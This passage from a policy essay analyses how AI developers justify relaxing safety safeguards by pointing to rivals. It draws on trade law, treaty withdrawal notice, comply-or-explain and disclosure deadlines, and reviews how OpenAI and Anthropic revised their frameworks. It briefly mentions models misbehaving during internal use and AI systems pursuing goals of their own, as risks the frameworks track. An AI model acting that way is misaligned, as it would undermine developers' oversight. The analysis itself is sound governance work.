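A could still publish narrower facts. It might report that its filter blocked 300 serious requests last month and that B's model gave useful answers to 270 of them. These figures wouldn't show where the attackers will go, but if B's model had answered only 30, the argument that attackers can simply use B's model would look very weak. A could give the requests to a government testing body instead of publishing them, since publication would help attackers.

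Even an accurate risk estimate can mislead if it covers only the latest step. The Frontier Model Forum warns of "risk creep", in which many small increases add up. If ten developers relax their safeguards in turn and each truthfully reports that it raised the total risk by 5%, the total rises by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). A justification should therefore also include the total increase in risk since a fixed date.

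### What an exit should cost

Governments have written escape clauses into trade agreements since the 1940s. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models two governments that have promised each other low tariffs. In each period, both face an unpredictable amount of pressure from their own industries to raise tariffs. Each government can keep its promise, accept a penalty for using the escape clause for that period, or break the agreement, after which the other government permanently stops cooperating.

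The result depends on how the cost of the clause compares with the value of staying in the agreement. In A's terms, suppose that keeping a credible safety framework is worth $1 billion to the company. The model would then predict the following:

| Cost of using the clause | Relaxing is worth $200 million | Relaxing is worth $600 million | Relaxing is worth $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Uses the clause | Uses the clause | Uses the clause |
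| $400 million | Keeps the safeguard | Uses the clause | Uses the clause |
| $1.5 billion | Keeps the safeguard | Keeps the safeguard | Abandons the framework |

At $50 million, A uses the clause whenever it is tempted, and the promise means very little. At $1.5 billion, A looks completely reliable until the temptation is large enough, and then it gives up the whole framework. Rosendorff and Milner show that two identical governments would agree on a cost between these extremes. They add that a government has to pay it visibly. The international institution in their model only checks that the government paid and tells the others, without punishing anyone.

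In practice, governments seem to avoid escape clauses that require compensation. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the treaty that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO), a government that used the main escape clause had to compensate the affected exporters or accept retaliation. Rosendorff and Milner report that governments invoked it 150 times between 1950 and 1994. Governments imposed anti-dumping duties, which target imports sold at unfairly low prices and don't require compensation, over two thousand times after 1970. The escape clause also had the strictest standard of proof, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference was due to the compensation requirement.

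This model is more helpful for preventing casual use of the clause than for catching pretexts. The cost shows how badly a government wants to leave, which works in trade because the clause was written more or less for governments under severe pressure at home. But A's clause depends on a fact about B, and A would want the $600 million just as much if that fact were false. A moderate cost would stop A from relaxing for trivial gains, but separating an honest A from a dishonest one would require a check on A's reasons.

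A similar problem arises in trade. In *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, Bagwell and Staiger (2004) consider governments that know how much pressure they are under when others don't, so others can't tell which governments really need to use the escape clause. One WTO rule discourages false claims of need by limiting how often a government can use the clause. After restricting imports of a product, a government usually has to wait at least two years before using the clause on that product again.

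### How trade law makes a government explain itself

Trade lawyers call these emergency import restrictions "safeguards". The word means nearly the opposite in AI, because a trade safeguard is the departure from the commitment. "Emergency tariff" is a less confusing name, although governments sometimes use quotas instead.

The WTO's *Agreement on Safeguards* sets out what a government must do to impose one:

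1. It investigates, after giving public notice. Importers, exporters and other interested parties can present evidence and answer each other.
2. It looks at measurable facts about the domestic industry, such as sales, profits and jobs, and has to show from objective evidence that imports caused serious injury. It can't count injury that had another cause.
3. It publishes a report with its findings and reasoned conclusions on every relevant issue of fact and law.
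4. It notifies a WTO committee when it opens the investigation, when it finds injury and when it decides to act.
5. It gives the main exporting countries a chance to discuss the measure before it applies or extends it.

Under this procedure, A would have to hear from B before deciding. B could describe its reviewers and offer to show an independent expert how they work. A's managers could no longer avoid the evidence by not asking for it, and if they went ahead, they would have to explain publicly why B's answer didn't persuade them.

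Other parts of the Agreement would transfer quite well. Investigators can ask a company that submits confidential information for a public summary, and may disregard the information if the company refuses without a good reason. In urgent cases, a government can impose a tariff for up to 200 days while it investigates, but it should refund the money if the investigation doesn't support the tariff. A would similarly have to hand back up to $5 million for each day of an unjustified relaxation. Emergency tariffs also expire after four years unless the government shows that it still needs them. A relaxation could likewise lapse after a few months unless A showed that B still had no safeguard.

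The rule on retaliation comes close to penalizing a government more for a bad reason than for a good one. Exporting countries can normally retaliate if they can't agree on compensation, but they have to wait three years if imports rose in absolute terms and the tariff complies with the Agreement. Only a government with a sound case therefore gets three years without retaliation. This is much better targeted than a uniform penalty, provided that someone can decide which cases are sound.

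### What happened when other countries challenged the reasons

Governments that had to defend their emergency tariffs before WTO panels nearly always lost. The United States became the first to win outright, in a 2021 case about solar panels, according to *WTO Panel Rejects China’s Solar Safeguard Challenge* (2021), a statement from the US trade representative's office. *Some Quick Reactions to the WTO Panel Report* (2021) notes that a US measure on tyres had succeeded earlier, but under separate rules that applied only to China.

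The losses don't show that the governments were lying. Zhou and Fang (2023), in *‘Unforeseen Developments’ Before and After US*, reviewed whether governments in the disputes from 1995 to 2022 had met the requirement that the rise in imports result from developments they couldn't have foreseen when they made their commitments. Only the United States, in the solar case, had met it. In most of the other disputes, investigators had ignored the requirement or dealt with it in a few lines, so even a government with a good reason could have lost.

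A few cases examined the reasons more closely, and they show how a detailed explanation helps a critic. India said that steel imports had surged because of events such as growing overcapacity abroad and the fall of the Russian currency. But most of the increase came from Japan and Korea, and India's investigators had no data on those countries' steel production or their exports to India. The panel could see the mismatch from India's own report. A might make a similar mistake by blaming B's new model when A's own figures showed that most attackers had moved to a different model two years earlier.

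Panels also judge the explanation in the published report and refuse to accept reasons that a government thinks of later. Zhou and Fang criticise the panel in the solar case partly for being too lenient about this. The rule matters for pretexts because, without it, A could wait for the investigators' findings and then choose a reason to fit them.

WTO panels are good at catching bad explanations, but it is much less clear that they can tell honest governments from dishonest ones. If honest governments lose nearly as often as dishonest ones, losing is weak evidence of dishonesty. Countries also choose which tariffs to challenge, and presumably pick those that are harder to defend. A strict test can also push governments to justify tariffs on other grounds. *The Solar Safeguards Panel Report* (2021), a blog post by a trade specialist, raises the possibility that the United States would have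 relied less on national-security tariffs if emergency tariffs had been easier to defend.

Other exceptions in WTO law have a similar record. In *WTO General Exceptions*, written for the campaign group Public Citizen, Rangel counted 48 attempts by governments to use the general exceptions, which cover aims such as protecting health. Only two succeeded. Third World Network reported that in 2022 panels rejected the US national-security defence in four disputes because the tariffs weren't imposed in time of war or another emergency in international relations.

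A government that loses a trade case often suffers less than one might expect. The United States imposed emergency tariffs on steel in March 2002, and eight WTO members challenged them. *United States – Definitive Safeguard Measures on Imports of Certain Steel Products* recounts that a panel ruled against every measure they challenged and that the United States dropped the tariffs in December 2003. By then American steelmakers had enjoyed about 20 months of protection, far longer than the 120 days A needs to earn its $600 million. WTO remedies generally don't compensate for past harm.

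Governments can also disable the body that reviews their reasons. The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals from panels, lost its quorum in December 2019 after the United States blocked new appointments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body*. A government that loses before a panel can now appeal to a body that can't decide the case.

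More governments are starting trade safeguard investigations, even though the resulting measures rarely survive a challenge. *A Sudden Surge of Safeguard Investigations* (2026) counts four new investigations in 2022, 14 in 2025 and 21 in roughly the first half of 2026. Some of these will end without a tariff. Governments may be going ahead because few expect a challenge to arrive in time to matter.

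### Notices that nobody has to approve

The procedure for giving reasons is much lighter in human-rights law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets a government suspend some rights, or "derogate" from them, in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The government must promptly tell the other parties to the treaty which rights it has suspended and why, but no outside body has to approve the notice first.

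*Emergency and Escape* (Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss, 2011) examines which governments filed these notices between 1976 and 2007. Most were stable democracies or countries whose courts could hold the executive to account. The study argues that these governments were reassuring voters and judges at home that the suspension was lawful and temporary. Governments that faced no such scrutiny had less reason to explain themselves, and often suspended rights without filing a notice.

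The study doesn't establish whether the reasons in the notices were true, but it suggests that a duty to explain works through people who can already punish whoever wrote the notice. If AI developers behave the same way, those with worried staff and cautious customers will file careful justifications, while those whose relaxations are most dangerous may file nothing.

British company law provides a better test of how good the explanations are. Under the "comply or explain" principle in the UK's corporate governance code, a listed company can ignore a recommendation, such as having enough independent directors, if it tells shareholders why. The shareholders then decide whether the reason is good enough.

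*Corporate Governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) examined 245 companies between 1998 and 2004. More of them followed the code over time, perhaps partly because some found it easier to comply than to explain. But those that departed from it often gave standard, uninformative explanations. A company might write that its board considers the present arrangements appropriate, which no shareholder could disprove.

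Those shareholders accepted boilerplate even though they owned the companies and had money at stake. Most people who would read A's justification have less at stake and less power over A. California's law on AI safety frameworks is closer to comply or explain than to the WTO procedure, because it requires a justification without specifying its contents. The British experience suggests that developers will soon be reusing a few safe sentences.

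### The census question

In March 2018, the US commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. States, cities and campaign groups sued, and the case reached the Supreme Court as *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019).

Ross's explanation was reasonable when read by itself. The Supreme Court accepted that the evidence before him could have supported adding the question, even though his own officials had advised against it. But thousands of pages of emails and other internal documents, along with testimony from officials, discredited the explanation. They showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after he took office, and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it. The Justice Department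 had asked for the data only after the Commerce Department prompted it to.

Five of the nine justices concluded that the stated reason seemed "contrived", and the Court sent the decision back to the department. The ruling came in late June 2019, just before the government's own deadline for printing the census forms, and the administration soon dropped the question.

A's case is quite similar. Outside testing would confirm A's statement that B's model answered dangerous requests, because the statement is true. Only records of what A's engineers told their managers, and what the managers did about it, would reveal the pretext. Such records probably exist at real developers. OpenAI promises to document what its Safety Advisory Group decides and why. Employees can request a summary of the group's recommendations, although the company can limit this for very sensitive information.

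But the census case depended on a law that requires federal agencies to give genuine reasons for their decisions and lets courts review those reasons. That law doesn't apply to A, and no general law requires the reasons a private company gives to be its real ones. Even with agencies, judges don't normally look behind the stated reasons without strong evidence of bad faith.

The Court also said that an official may have unstated reasons as well as a stated one. This is sensible, and it matters here because even an honest A wants the $600 million. *The Political Economy of WTO Exceptions* (2022) argues similarly that governments nearly always have mixed motives, and that a trade measure should qualify for an exception if its main purpose is a permitted aim. Even that test requires more inquiry into motives than A's case needs. An investigator can ask what A knew about B's reviewers on the day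 of its announcement, without weighing A's greed against its concern for fair competition.

### What catches a pretext

The procedures that caught bad reasons involved someone with a motive to check them, such as the exporters who stood to lose sales because of the tariffs or the states that feared an undercount. They also had a fixed record to check against and a judge independent of the party giving the reasons. Under comply or explain, companies wrote plenty of explanations, but readers had no access to the companies' files and nobody could rule an explanation inadequate.

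Of these features, access to internal records matters most in A's case. The WTO procedure would catch A if A reasoned carelessly, but a careful liar could write a thorough report that left out one email. The EU's AI Office has better access than the public because it receives nearly unredacted frameworks and can demand further documents, but it would have to suspect something before it asked for the right ones.

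A regulator could make a pretext easier to expose by requiring A to preserve everything its staff had written about B's safeguards and to hand it over with the justification. Managers who expect this will put less in writing. The regulator could partly address that by also requiring a senior executive to sign a statement that they have asked the relevant staff and know of no evidence that B has the safeguard, much as US chief executives certify their companies' accounts. If an executive signed that statement in the example, any of the engineers could later reveal that it was false.

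## Notice periods and the time rivals need to correct course

An engineer who could contradict Developer A's signed statement may need weeks to decide whether to speak up, and a notice period keeps A from earning its extra $5 million a day during that time. The delay costs A money even if Developer B does nothing, but giving B more time helps only if B wants to use it.

### What waiting costs A

Each day of notice uses up one of the 120 days before A's next model, so 60 days' notice cuts its gain from $600 million to $300 million. After $100 million in criticism, A would net $200 million from an unexposed pretext, while exposure would still cost it $2 billion. A pretext therefore stops paying at a 10% chance of exposure, compared with 25% without notice. Deterring A at 10% without notice required a $3 billion bond.

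| Notice | A's gain from relaxing | Gain after criticism | Chance of exposure needed to deter a pretext |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $600 million | $500 million | 25% |
| 30 days | $450 million | $350 million | 17.5% |
| 60 days | $300 million | $200 million | 10% |
| 90 days | $150 million | $50 million | 2.5% |
| 100 days | $100 million | Nothing | None |

The break-even chance is slightly lower if the exposure comes during the notice period, because A then never gets to relax its safeguards. With 60 days' notice, A would lose the $300 million as well as the $2 billion, and the break-even chance would be about 8.7%.

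Waiting costs an honest A just as much. A 60-day notice period cuts its net gain from $500 million to $200 million, and a 100-day period cuts it to zero because criticism costs A everything it earns. With a longer period, A would keep its safeguard even though B really has none. So if the chance of exposure is 10%, a notice period has to be longer than 60 days to stop pretexts and shorter than 100 days to keep honest relaxation profitable. If outsiders also wrongly condemn 5% of honest developers, the upper limit drops to 80 days.

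One advantage of a delay over a fine or a bond is that a developer loses more when it has more to gain from relaxing its safeguards. If relaxing earned A $10 million a day, 60 days' notice would cost it $600 million, and the regulator wouldn't need A's sales forecasts to set that amount. But a delay is a weaker deterrent when the benefits last longer. If A expected to sell the unrestricted product for two years, 60 days' notice would take away only about 8% of the gain.

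### Whether B can finish in time

Suppose B needs 45 days to build the missing safeguard and starts on the day A declares. Developer C relaxes its safeguards 20 days after A does, and Developer D does so 20 days after C. Only A has to give notice.

| | No notice | 30 days' notice | 60 days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A would relax | Day 0 | Day 30 | Day 60 |
| C would relax | Day 20 | Day 50 | Day 80 |
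| D would relax | Day 40 | Day 70 | Day 100 |
| B's safeguard is ready | Day 45 | Day 45 | Day 45 |
| Already relaxed by day 45 | A, C and D | A | Nobody |

Without notice, B finishes five days too late to influence anyone. It is then the only one of the four developers with the safeguard, and could cite the other three as a reason to drop it again.

With 30 days' notice, only A has relaxed when B finishes. Whether the cascade stops there depends on A. If A has promised to restore its safeguard within five days of B proving that it has one, A's safeguard comes back on day 50, the same day C would have dropped its own, which leaves almost no margin. If A leaves its safeguard off, C can cite A, and the cascade continues even though B has corrected its mistake.

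With 60 days' notice, developer B finishes correcting course 15 days before developer A is due to relax its safeguards. This stops the cascade only if A's declaration lapses once B has corrected course. Otherwise, A can still relax its safeguards on day 60.

B also has to start promptly. If it spends 20 days arguing about whether A is right, it finishes on day 65, five days after A relaxes its safeguards. A specific justification helps because B can start work on a named gap.

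A notice rule works better if it covers every developer. If C and D also had to give 30 days' notice, and each declared 20 days after the previous relaxation, C would relax on day 80 and D on day 130. An industry-wide 30-day rule would delay C as long as a 60-day promise by A alone.

### When B would want to

If B's lapse was a mistake, such as a software update that switched off its filter without anyone noticing, B will probably fix it. A private email from A would then work as well as a public declaration, and the notice period mainly stops A from acting before B has read the message.

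If B left the safeguard out deliberately, its response depends on how it fares once A has relaxed too. Here are two versions of B, with made-up figures for its daily profit compared with a world in which both companies have the safeguard:

| | Both have the safeguard | Only B lacks it | Both lack it |
|---|---|---|---|
| B prefers mutual safeguards | $0 | +$3 million | −$1 million |
| B prefers mutual relaxation | $0 | +$3 million | +$1 million |

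Even if B would rather both companies have the safeguard than neither, it profits from being the only one without it. Once A relaxes too, B loses its extra customers and still faces the risk of an accident or a stricter law. B learns from A's declaration that it can't stay the only one for more than another 60 days. After that, it will make $0 a day if it has restored the safeguard and lose $1 million a day if it hasn't, so it should restore it. But B earns $3 million for each day it delays, so it has a reason to start on day 15 and finish on day 60. A longer notice period might only make such a company start later.

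B also has to believe that A will keep its own safeguard in return. If B expects A to find another excuse to relax it, restoring B's safeguard would leave B at a disadvantage.

If B prefers mutual relaxation, it won't restore its safeguards. It might sell mainly to people who dislike restrictions, or it might have already published its model's weights, making it too late to add monitoring. Then A relaxes on day 60, C on day 80 and D on day 100, so the notice period has only postponed the cascade. The delay still has some value, because A, C and D each keep their safeguards for 60 more days and governments get two months to intervene. If no government does, all four developers end up with relaxed safeguards, as they would have without the notice period.

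### How notice can backfire

C's 20 days include time for engineering work and internal approval. If C and D do this work during A's notice period, they can relax on the same day as A. With 30 days' notice, all three would relax on day 30, and B's safeguard would be ready 15 days too late for any of them. With 60 days' notice, B would still finish before they relaxed.

If C treats A's declaration as a good enough reason, it could relax on day 20, while A's safeguard is still in place. Whether C can do this depends on the wording of its clause. An announcement alone wouldn't trigger OpenAI's clause, but Anthropic's old footnote left more room to act on a forecast. A notice rule should let developers cite a rival's relaxation as justification only after it has taken effect.

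A may also find it hard to withdraw its declaration. Backing down has an audience cost, and by day 45 A has already taken most of the $100 million loss from criticism and would recover little of it by stopping. On day 0, A was weighing a net gain of $200 million, but by day 45 it can collect the full $300 million by going ahead.

A can reduce the embarrassment by making the declaration conditional from the start: "We will remove this filter on 1 March unless B shows that it has one." If B does so, A can keep the filter without breaking its word. But a developer that wants the $300 million may not care about embarrassment, so it would be safer for the declaration to lapse automatically.

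Attackers can also learn from a detailed declaration that B's model has no protection, and B may need 45 days to add some. People who find software flaws have long dealt with this problem by telling the vendor privately before telling the public.

### Notice in arms-control treaties

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets a country leave if it gives the UN Security Council three months' notice and its reasons for leaving. Bunn and Rhinelander explain in *NPT Withdrawal* that the notice period was meant to give the Council time to deal with any withdrawal that might threaten peace.

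North Korea gave the first such notice in March 1993, after international inspectors tried to examine a suspected nuclear site (Los Angeles Times, 1993). It cited a threatening military exercise and a lack of objectivity among the inspectors (Bunn and Timerbaev, 2005). According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, the Security Council did not act effectively, but a US offer to negotiate persuaded North Korea to suspend its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. North Korea later won concessions on energy supplies, according to RFE/RL.

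Notice partly succeeded here, because the three months gave the United States time to make an offer. The episode also shows that a country can use notice to bargain. A could similarly declare a relaxation it doesn't much want and see what B or a government will offer in return for cancelling it.

On 10 January 2003, North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) the next day. It argued that it had already used up all but one day of its notice period in 1993. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* reports a general view that the withdrawal took effect only on 10 April, after a full three months. The additional time achieved little, and the Acronym Institute describes the April date as passing quietly. North Korea had also said that it had no intention of making nuclear weapons (PBS, 2003), but it tested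 one in October 2006.

An AI developer could try the same trick. It might declare a relaxation with 60 days' notice, withdraw the declaration on day 59, and claim years later that it has to wait only one more day. A rule can prevent this by requiring a new full notice period after any withdrawal.

The Martin Center also warned that North Korea's exit could trigger further defections. No other country left the NPT in the following 20 years, so one departure doesn't always lead to others.

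The United States has given notice under three arms-control treaties this century, each of which required six months:

| Treaty | What it restricted or allowed | Notice given | Took effect | What Russia did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Limited defences against long-range missiles | December 2001 | June 2002 | Declared the next day that the START II arms treaty no longer bound it |
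| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | February 2019 | August 2019 | Suspended its own participation within a day |
| Open Skies Treaty | Allowed unarmed observation flights over members' territory | May 2020 | November 2020 | Left in December 2021 |

In the ABM case, the United States wanted to build missile defences and didn't accuse Russia of breaking the treaty, so Russia had nothing to correct. The INF case is much closer to A's. The United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile and in December 2018 gave it 60 days to comply, then gave formal notice of withdrawal in February 2019. Russia denied the accusation and kept the missile. Under Open Skies, the United States complained that Russia was limiting flights and offered to reconsider leaving if Russia complied, but left on schedule with the dispute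 unresolved.

None of the three American notices led to a correction. Governments usually give notice after diplomacy has failed, which weakens this as evidence against notice periods. When the United States gave notice that it would leave the INF Treaty, it had been accusing Russia of breaking the treaty since 2014. Rivals willing to correct course when asked had probably done so before anyone gave notice.

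The INF case also shows two ways to get around a waiting period. The United States suspended its treaty obligations when it gave notice, as if A had switched off its filter on the day of its declaration. It also used the six months to prepare, and tested a ground-launched missile about two weeks after the treaty ended.

### Deadlines for fixing software

Notice has worked better in computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately, sets a deadline, and publishes the details once it passes, whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has mostly allowed vendors 90 days.

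According to Project Zero (2019), in figures updated to July 2025, vendors had dealt with 1,927 flaws since the team introduced a 14-day grace period in February 2015:

| Outcome | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed within 90 days | 1,629 | 84.5% |
| Fixed in the grace period | 238 | 12.4% |
| Published without a fix | 60 | 3.1% |

Before they used deadlines, Project Zero's researchers let vendors set the timetable for fixes. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Later, one vendor's response time fell by 40% over seven years and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. The deadlines probably helped, though there was no control group and vendors may have been getting faster anyway. Project Zero enforced the deadlines consistently, extending only 10 of 2,103.

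The 97% figure from software is not a reliable estimate of how many AI developers would add a missing safeguard on time. A software vendor rarely profits from a flaw, and publishing the flaw endangers its customers. B, however, may be earning $3 million a day from its missing safeguard, and A's threatened response might not hurt it. The figures are most relevant if B's missing safeguard is a mistake.

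Even willing vendors may not have the capacity to meet a deadline. Anthropic (2026) reports that by 2 November it had disclosed 5,087 flaws found by its AI models to open-source maintainers, who had patched 629. Many of the disclosures may have been too recent for a fix, so these figures don't give a failure rate. But some serious flaws had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without being published, and Anthropic gave their maintainers another 30 days.

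In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic both announced shorter disclosure deadlines. Project Zero plans to cut its deadline from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028 (Silvanovich, *Policy and Disclosure*, 2026). Anthropic will give vendors 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, starting with flaws it reports in January 2027 (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). AI has made it more likely that an attacker will find the same flaw while the vendor is still working on it, so a long private period protects users less well than it did.

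Project Zero is shortening its deadline gradually because vendors warned that a sudden cut would leave flaws unfixed when Project Zero published them. They also said that some vendors might stop trying if the deadline was impossible to meet. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes a similar objection to the new policy from the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who said that software maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up".

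A notice rule for AI developers could include the same private stage. A would send its evidence to B and a regulator, wait perhaps two weeks, and then make its public declaration if B hadn't responded adequately. Attackers would learn about the gap later, and B could fix an honest mistake without a public argument. But the public would also learn later, so these two weeks should be in addition to the public notice period.

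When a vendor refuses to fix a flaw, Project Zero publishes immediately, since there is no fix to wait for. If B announced that it would never add the safeguard, A could reasonably ask to cut its notice short too. But A's notice period also serves governments, staff and other developers, so B's refusal isn't a good enough reason to end it.

### How long the notice should be

The leading AI model often changes within two months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead had changed 17 times since February 2024 on an index of overall model performance maintained by Epoch AI, a research organisation. The median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led for longer, just over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

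A 60-day notice period would therefore last longer than a typical lead. This matters if A earns most of its money while its model is the best available. Suppose A would earn an extra $8 million a day for its first seven weeks and $3 million a day for the remaining 71 days, a total of about $605 million. Waiting 60 days would leave it with $180 million, or $80 million after the cost of criticism. Relaxing on a pretext would then become unprofitable at a 4% chance of exposure, but an honest A would also have little reason to relax its safeguards.

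B may also release a new model while A's notice is running. If each release restarted the notice, and B released a model every seven weeks, A could never complete a 60-day notice. If A didn't have to check again, it could relax its safeguards because of a model that B had already replaced with a safer one. A sensible compromise would require A to confirm on the last day that B still lacks the safeguard, without restarting the notice.

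Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks suggests that a leading developer can tolerate a wait about that long. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reported that the company's shares were up 8% after the announcement. But delaying training is different from giving up sales of an existing product, and other news may have moved the shares.

In the example, 60 days is reasonable because B needs 45 days to add the safeguard and honest relaxation remains profitable until day 100. If B needed 110 days, no notice period could give it enough time and also keep honest relaxation profitable. The right length also depends on the safeguard, because a developer might restore a filter within days but need months to hire and train a team of reviewers. A regulator could set different periods for different safeguards and announce any reductions in those periods well in advance,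 as Project Zero has done.

### Emergencies

Developer A might have a good reason to relax a safeguard immediately. Its filter might be blocking hospital staff who need help with an ongoing cyberattack, or its monitoring software might be leaking customers' data. Losing sales to B isn't such an emergency, because the notice period is supposed to make A wait despite those losses.

Deadlines for disclosing computer security flaws can be shortened or extended. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* shortens the deadline to seven days if attackers are already exploiting a flaw. The team can also delay publication if publishing would probably cause very large-scale harm and waiting would help prevent it. It records these exceptions publicly, and granted five over a 12-year period.

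An emergency exception for A could work in much the same way. A would explain the emergency publicly on the day it relaxed the safeguard, limit the change to the people who needed it and restore the safeguard after, say, 14 days unless a regulator agreed to an extension. It would also hand over any extra earnings from those 14 days, up to $70 million. A developer with a real emergency would still accept these terms, but inventing one to make money would no longer pay off.

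### Competition law

A public declaration that A will keep its safeguard if B adds one, and drop it otherwise, also tells a competitor how A plans to compete. US law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sometimes acts against companies that merely invite such an agreement. In 2006 it settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts. On a public call with analysts, the company's chief executive had offered to end a price war with its main rival, and said Valassis would return to low prices if the rival didn't cooperate. A's declaration would have a similar form, but would concern a safety measure instead of a price.

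This risk became more concrete in September 2026, when subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs cite an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, and the other companies' public replies on the same day, as evidence of an illegal deal to slow AI development. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. These are only allegations, but they could lead a cautious lawyer to advise B not to respond publicly to A's declaration.

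AI companies have asked for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes officials as sceptical that companies need one to cooperate on safety. It adds that US guidance from 2014 gives some reassurance to companies that share technical information about cyber threats, but doesn't necessarily settle whether AI companies can coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

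Telling B which dangerous requests its model answers would be fairly close to sharing information about a cyber threat. For A to tell B the date on which A will change its own product is riskier. A legal duty to give notice would help, because A could show that it made the declaration to comply with the law. Sending A's evidence to a regulator would be safer still, as the regulator could pass the technical details to B and leave each company to make its own decision.

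Notice also gives A, C and D 60 days to discuss relaxing their safeguards together, and competition law could be useful against that. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. The carmakers had the technology to clean it better than the law required but agreed not to compete on doing so.

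## What happened when AI developers weakened published commitments

No AI developer is known to have followed the whole sequence in the example, from accusing a rival to switching off a safeguard. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both weakened earlier promises by rewriting their safety frameworks. Each started using its new rules on the day it published them, and neither seems to have faced serious consequences.

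### OpenAI's 2025 rewrite

OpenAI released version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, the same date the document carries. In this version, OpenAI added the clause about rivals, stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, and reduced the number of risk levels from four to two.

Under the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reached the Critical level for persuasion if it could produce content that would move almost anyone to act. OpenAI explained in 2025 that such risks didn't fit its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi agreed that much of the response to AI persuasion has to come from society at large, but didn't think this excused OpenAI from tracking it.

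OpenAI removed the Low and Medium risk levels. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi concedes that these levels rarely changed what OpenAI did, since everyone accepted that it could release Medium-risk models. But they helped outsiders compare models. Readers can no longer see a model move from Low to Medium as an early sign that it is approaching the level at which OpenAI must add safeguards.

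Other parts of the framework got stricter. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the blog ailabwatch judged the new version clearly better, partly because it covered models that misbehave while OpenAI is using them internally. The blog still called it "totally inadequate", because OpenAI hardly specified how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. A mixed rewrite like this is harder to punish than a single broken promise, because the developer can point to the improvements.

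OpenAI doesn't appear to have invoked the clause about rivals since then. It would have to acknowledge doing so publicly, and no such acknowledgement is known. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity and said that the model needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI could still have used the same reasoning less openly, because its ordinary safety review can take rivals' models into account without any acknowledgement.

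### Rules that changed as they became hard to follow

Anthropic publishes a log of every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, with the date each took effect. In the log, Anthropic (2026) is fairly open about what changed. Several changes came at about the time a rule became difficult to follow.

In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished its latest round of capability tests three days after a three-month deadline. Version 2 of the policy, which took effect the same day, extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said this would prevent rushed, lower-quality tests. The explanation is reasonable, and the three-day delay was trivial.

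Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) also widened the exception for competitors' conduct. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post on the Centre for the Governance of AI's blog, that the original 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2 onwards, Anthropic could loosen them if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

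The next weakening concerned Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections meant to stop people from stealing the weights of its more dangerous models. The standard had explicitly excluded only one kind of employee, a highly sophisticated insider controlled by a foreign state. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic could now meet its standard without being able to stop a skilled engineer with wide access from copying the weights and selling them.

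Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections later the same month, so it had eased the standard just before having to meet it. In the log, Anthropic calls the change "a minor revision" and gives no reason, but refers readers to a longer changelog.

Anthropic also weakened a commitment about AI systems that do AI research. Its policy set a threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, hadn't crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later, version 3 of the policy dropped that threshold and kept only a much higher one, the ability to compress two years of AI progress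 into one.

The timing of these changes is suspicious enough to justify a closer look at Anthropic's records, such as what its security team thought in May 2025 about meeting the older standard. But the timing doesn't prove that the company weakened its rules to avoid having to meet them. A developer learns most about a rule's faults when it first has to apply the rule, so honest revisions will tend to come at the same moments as self-serving ones. Anthropic also wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it had concluded that the threshold didn't require one.

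A notice period would have mattered here even without such an investigation. If Anthropic had needed to give 60 days' notice of version 2.2, the narrower wording wouldn't have applied until mid-July. Anthropic would have had to meet the older standard in May, delay its model's release or admit that it was falling short.

### What version 3 took away

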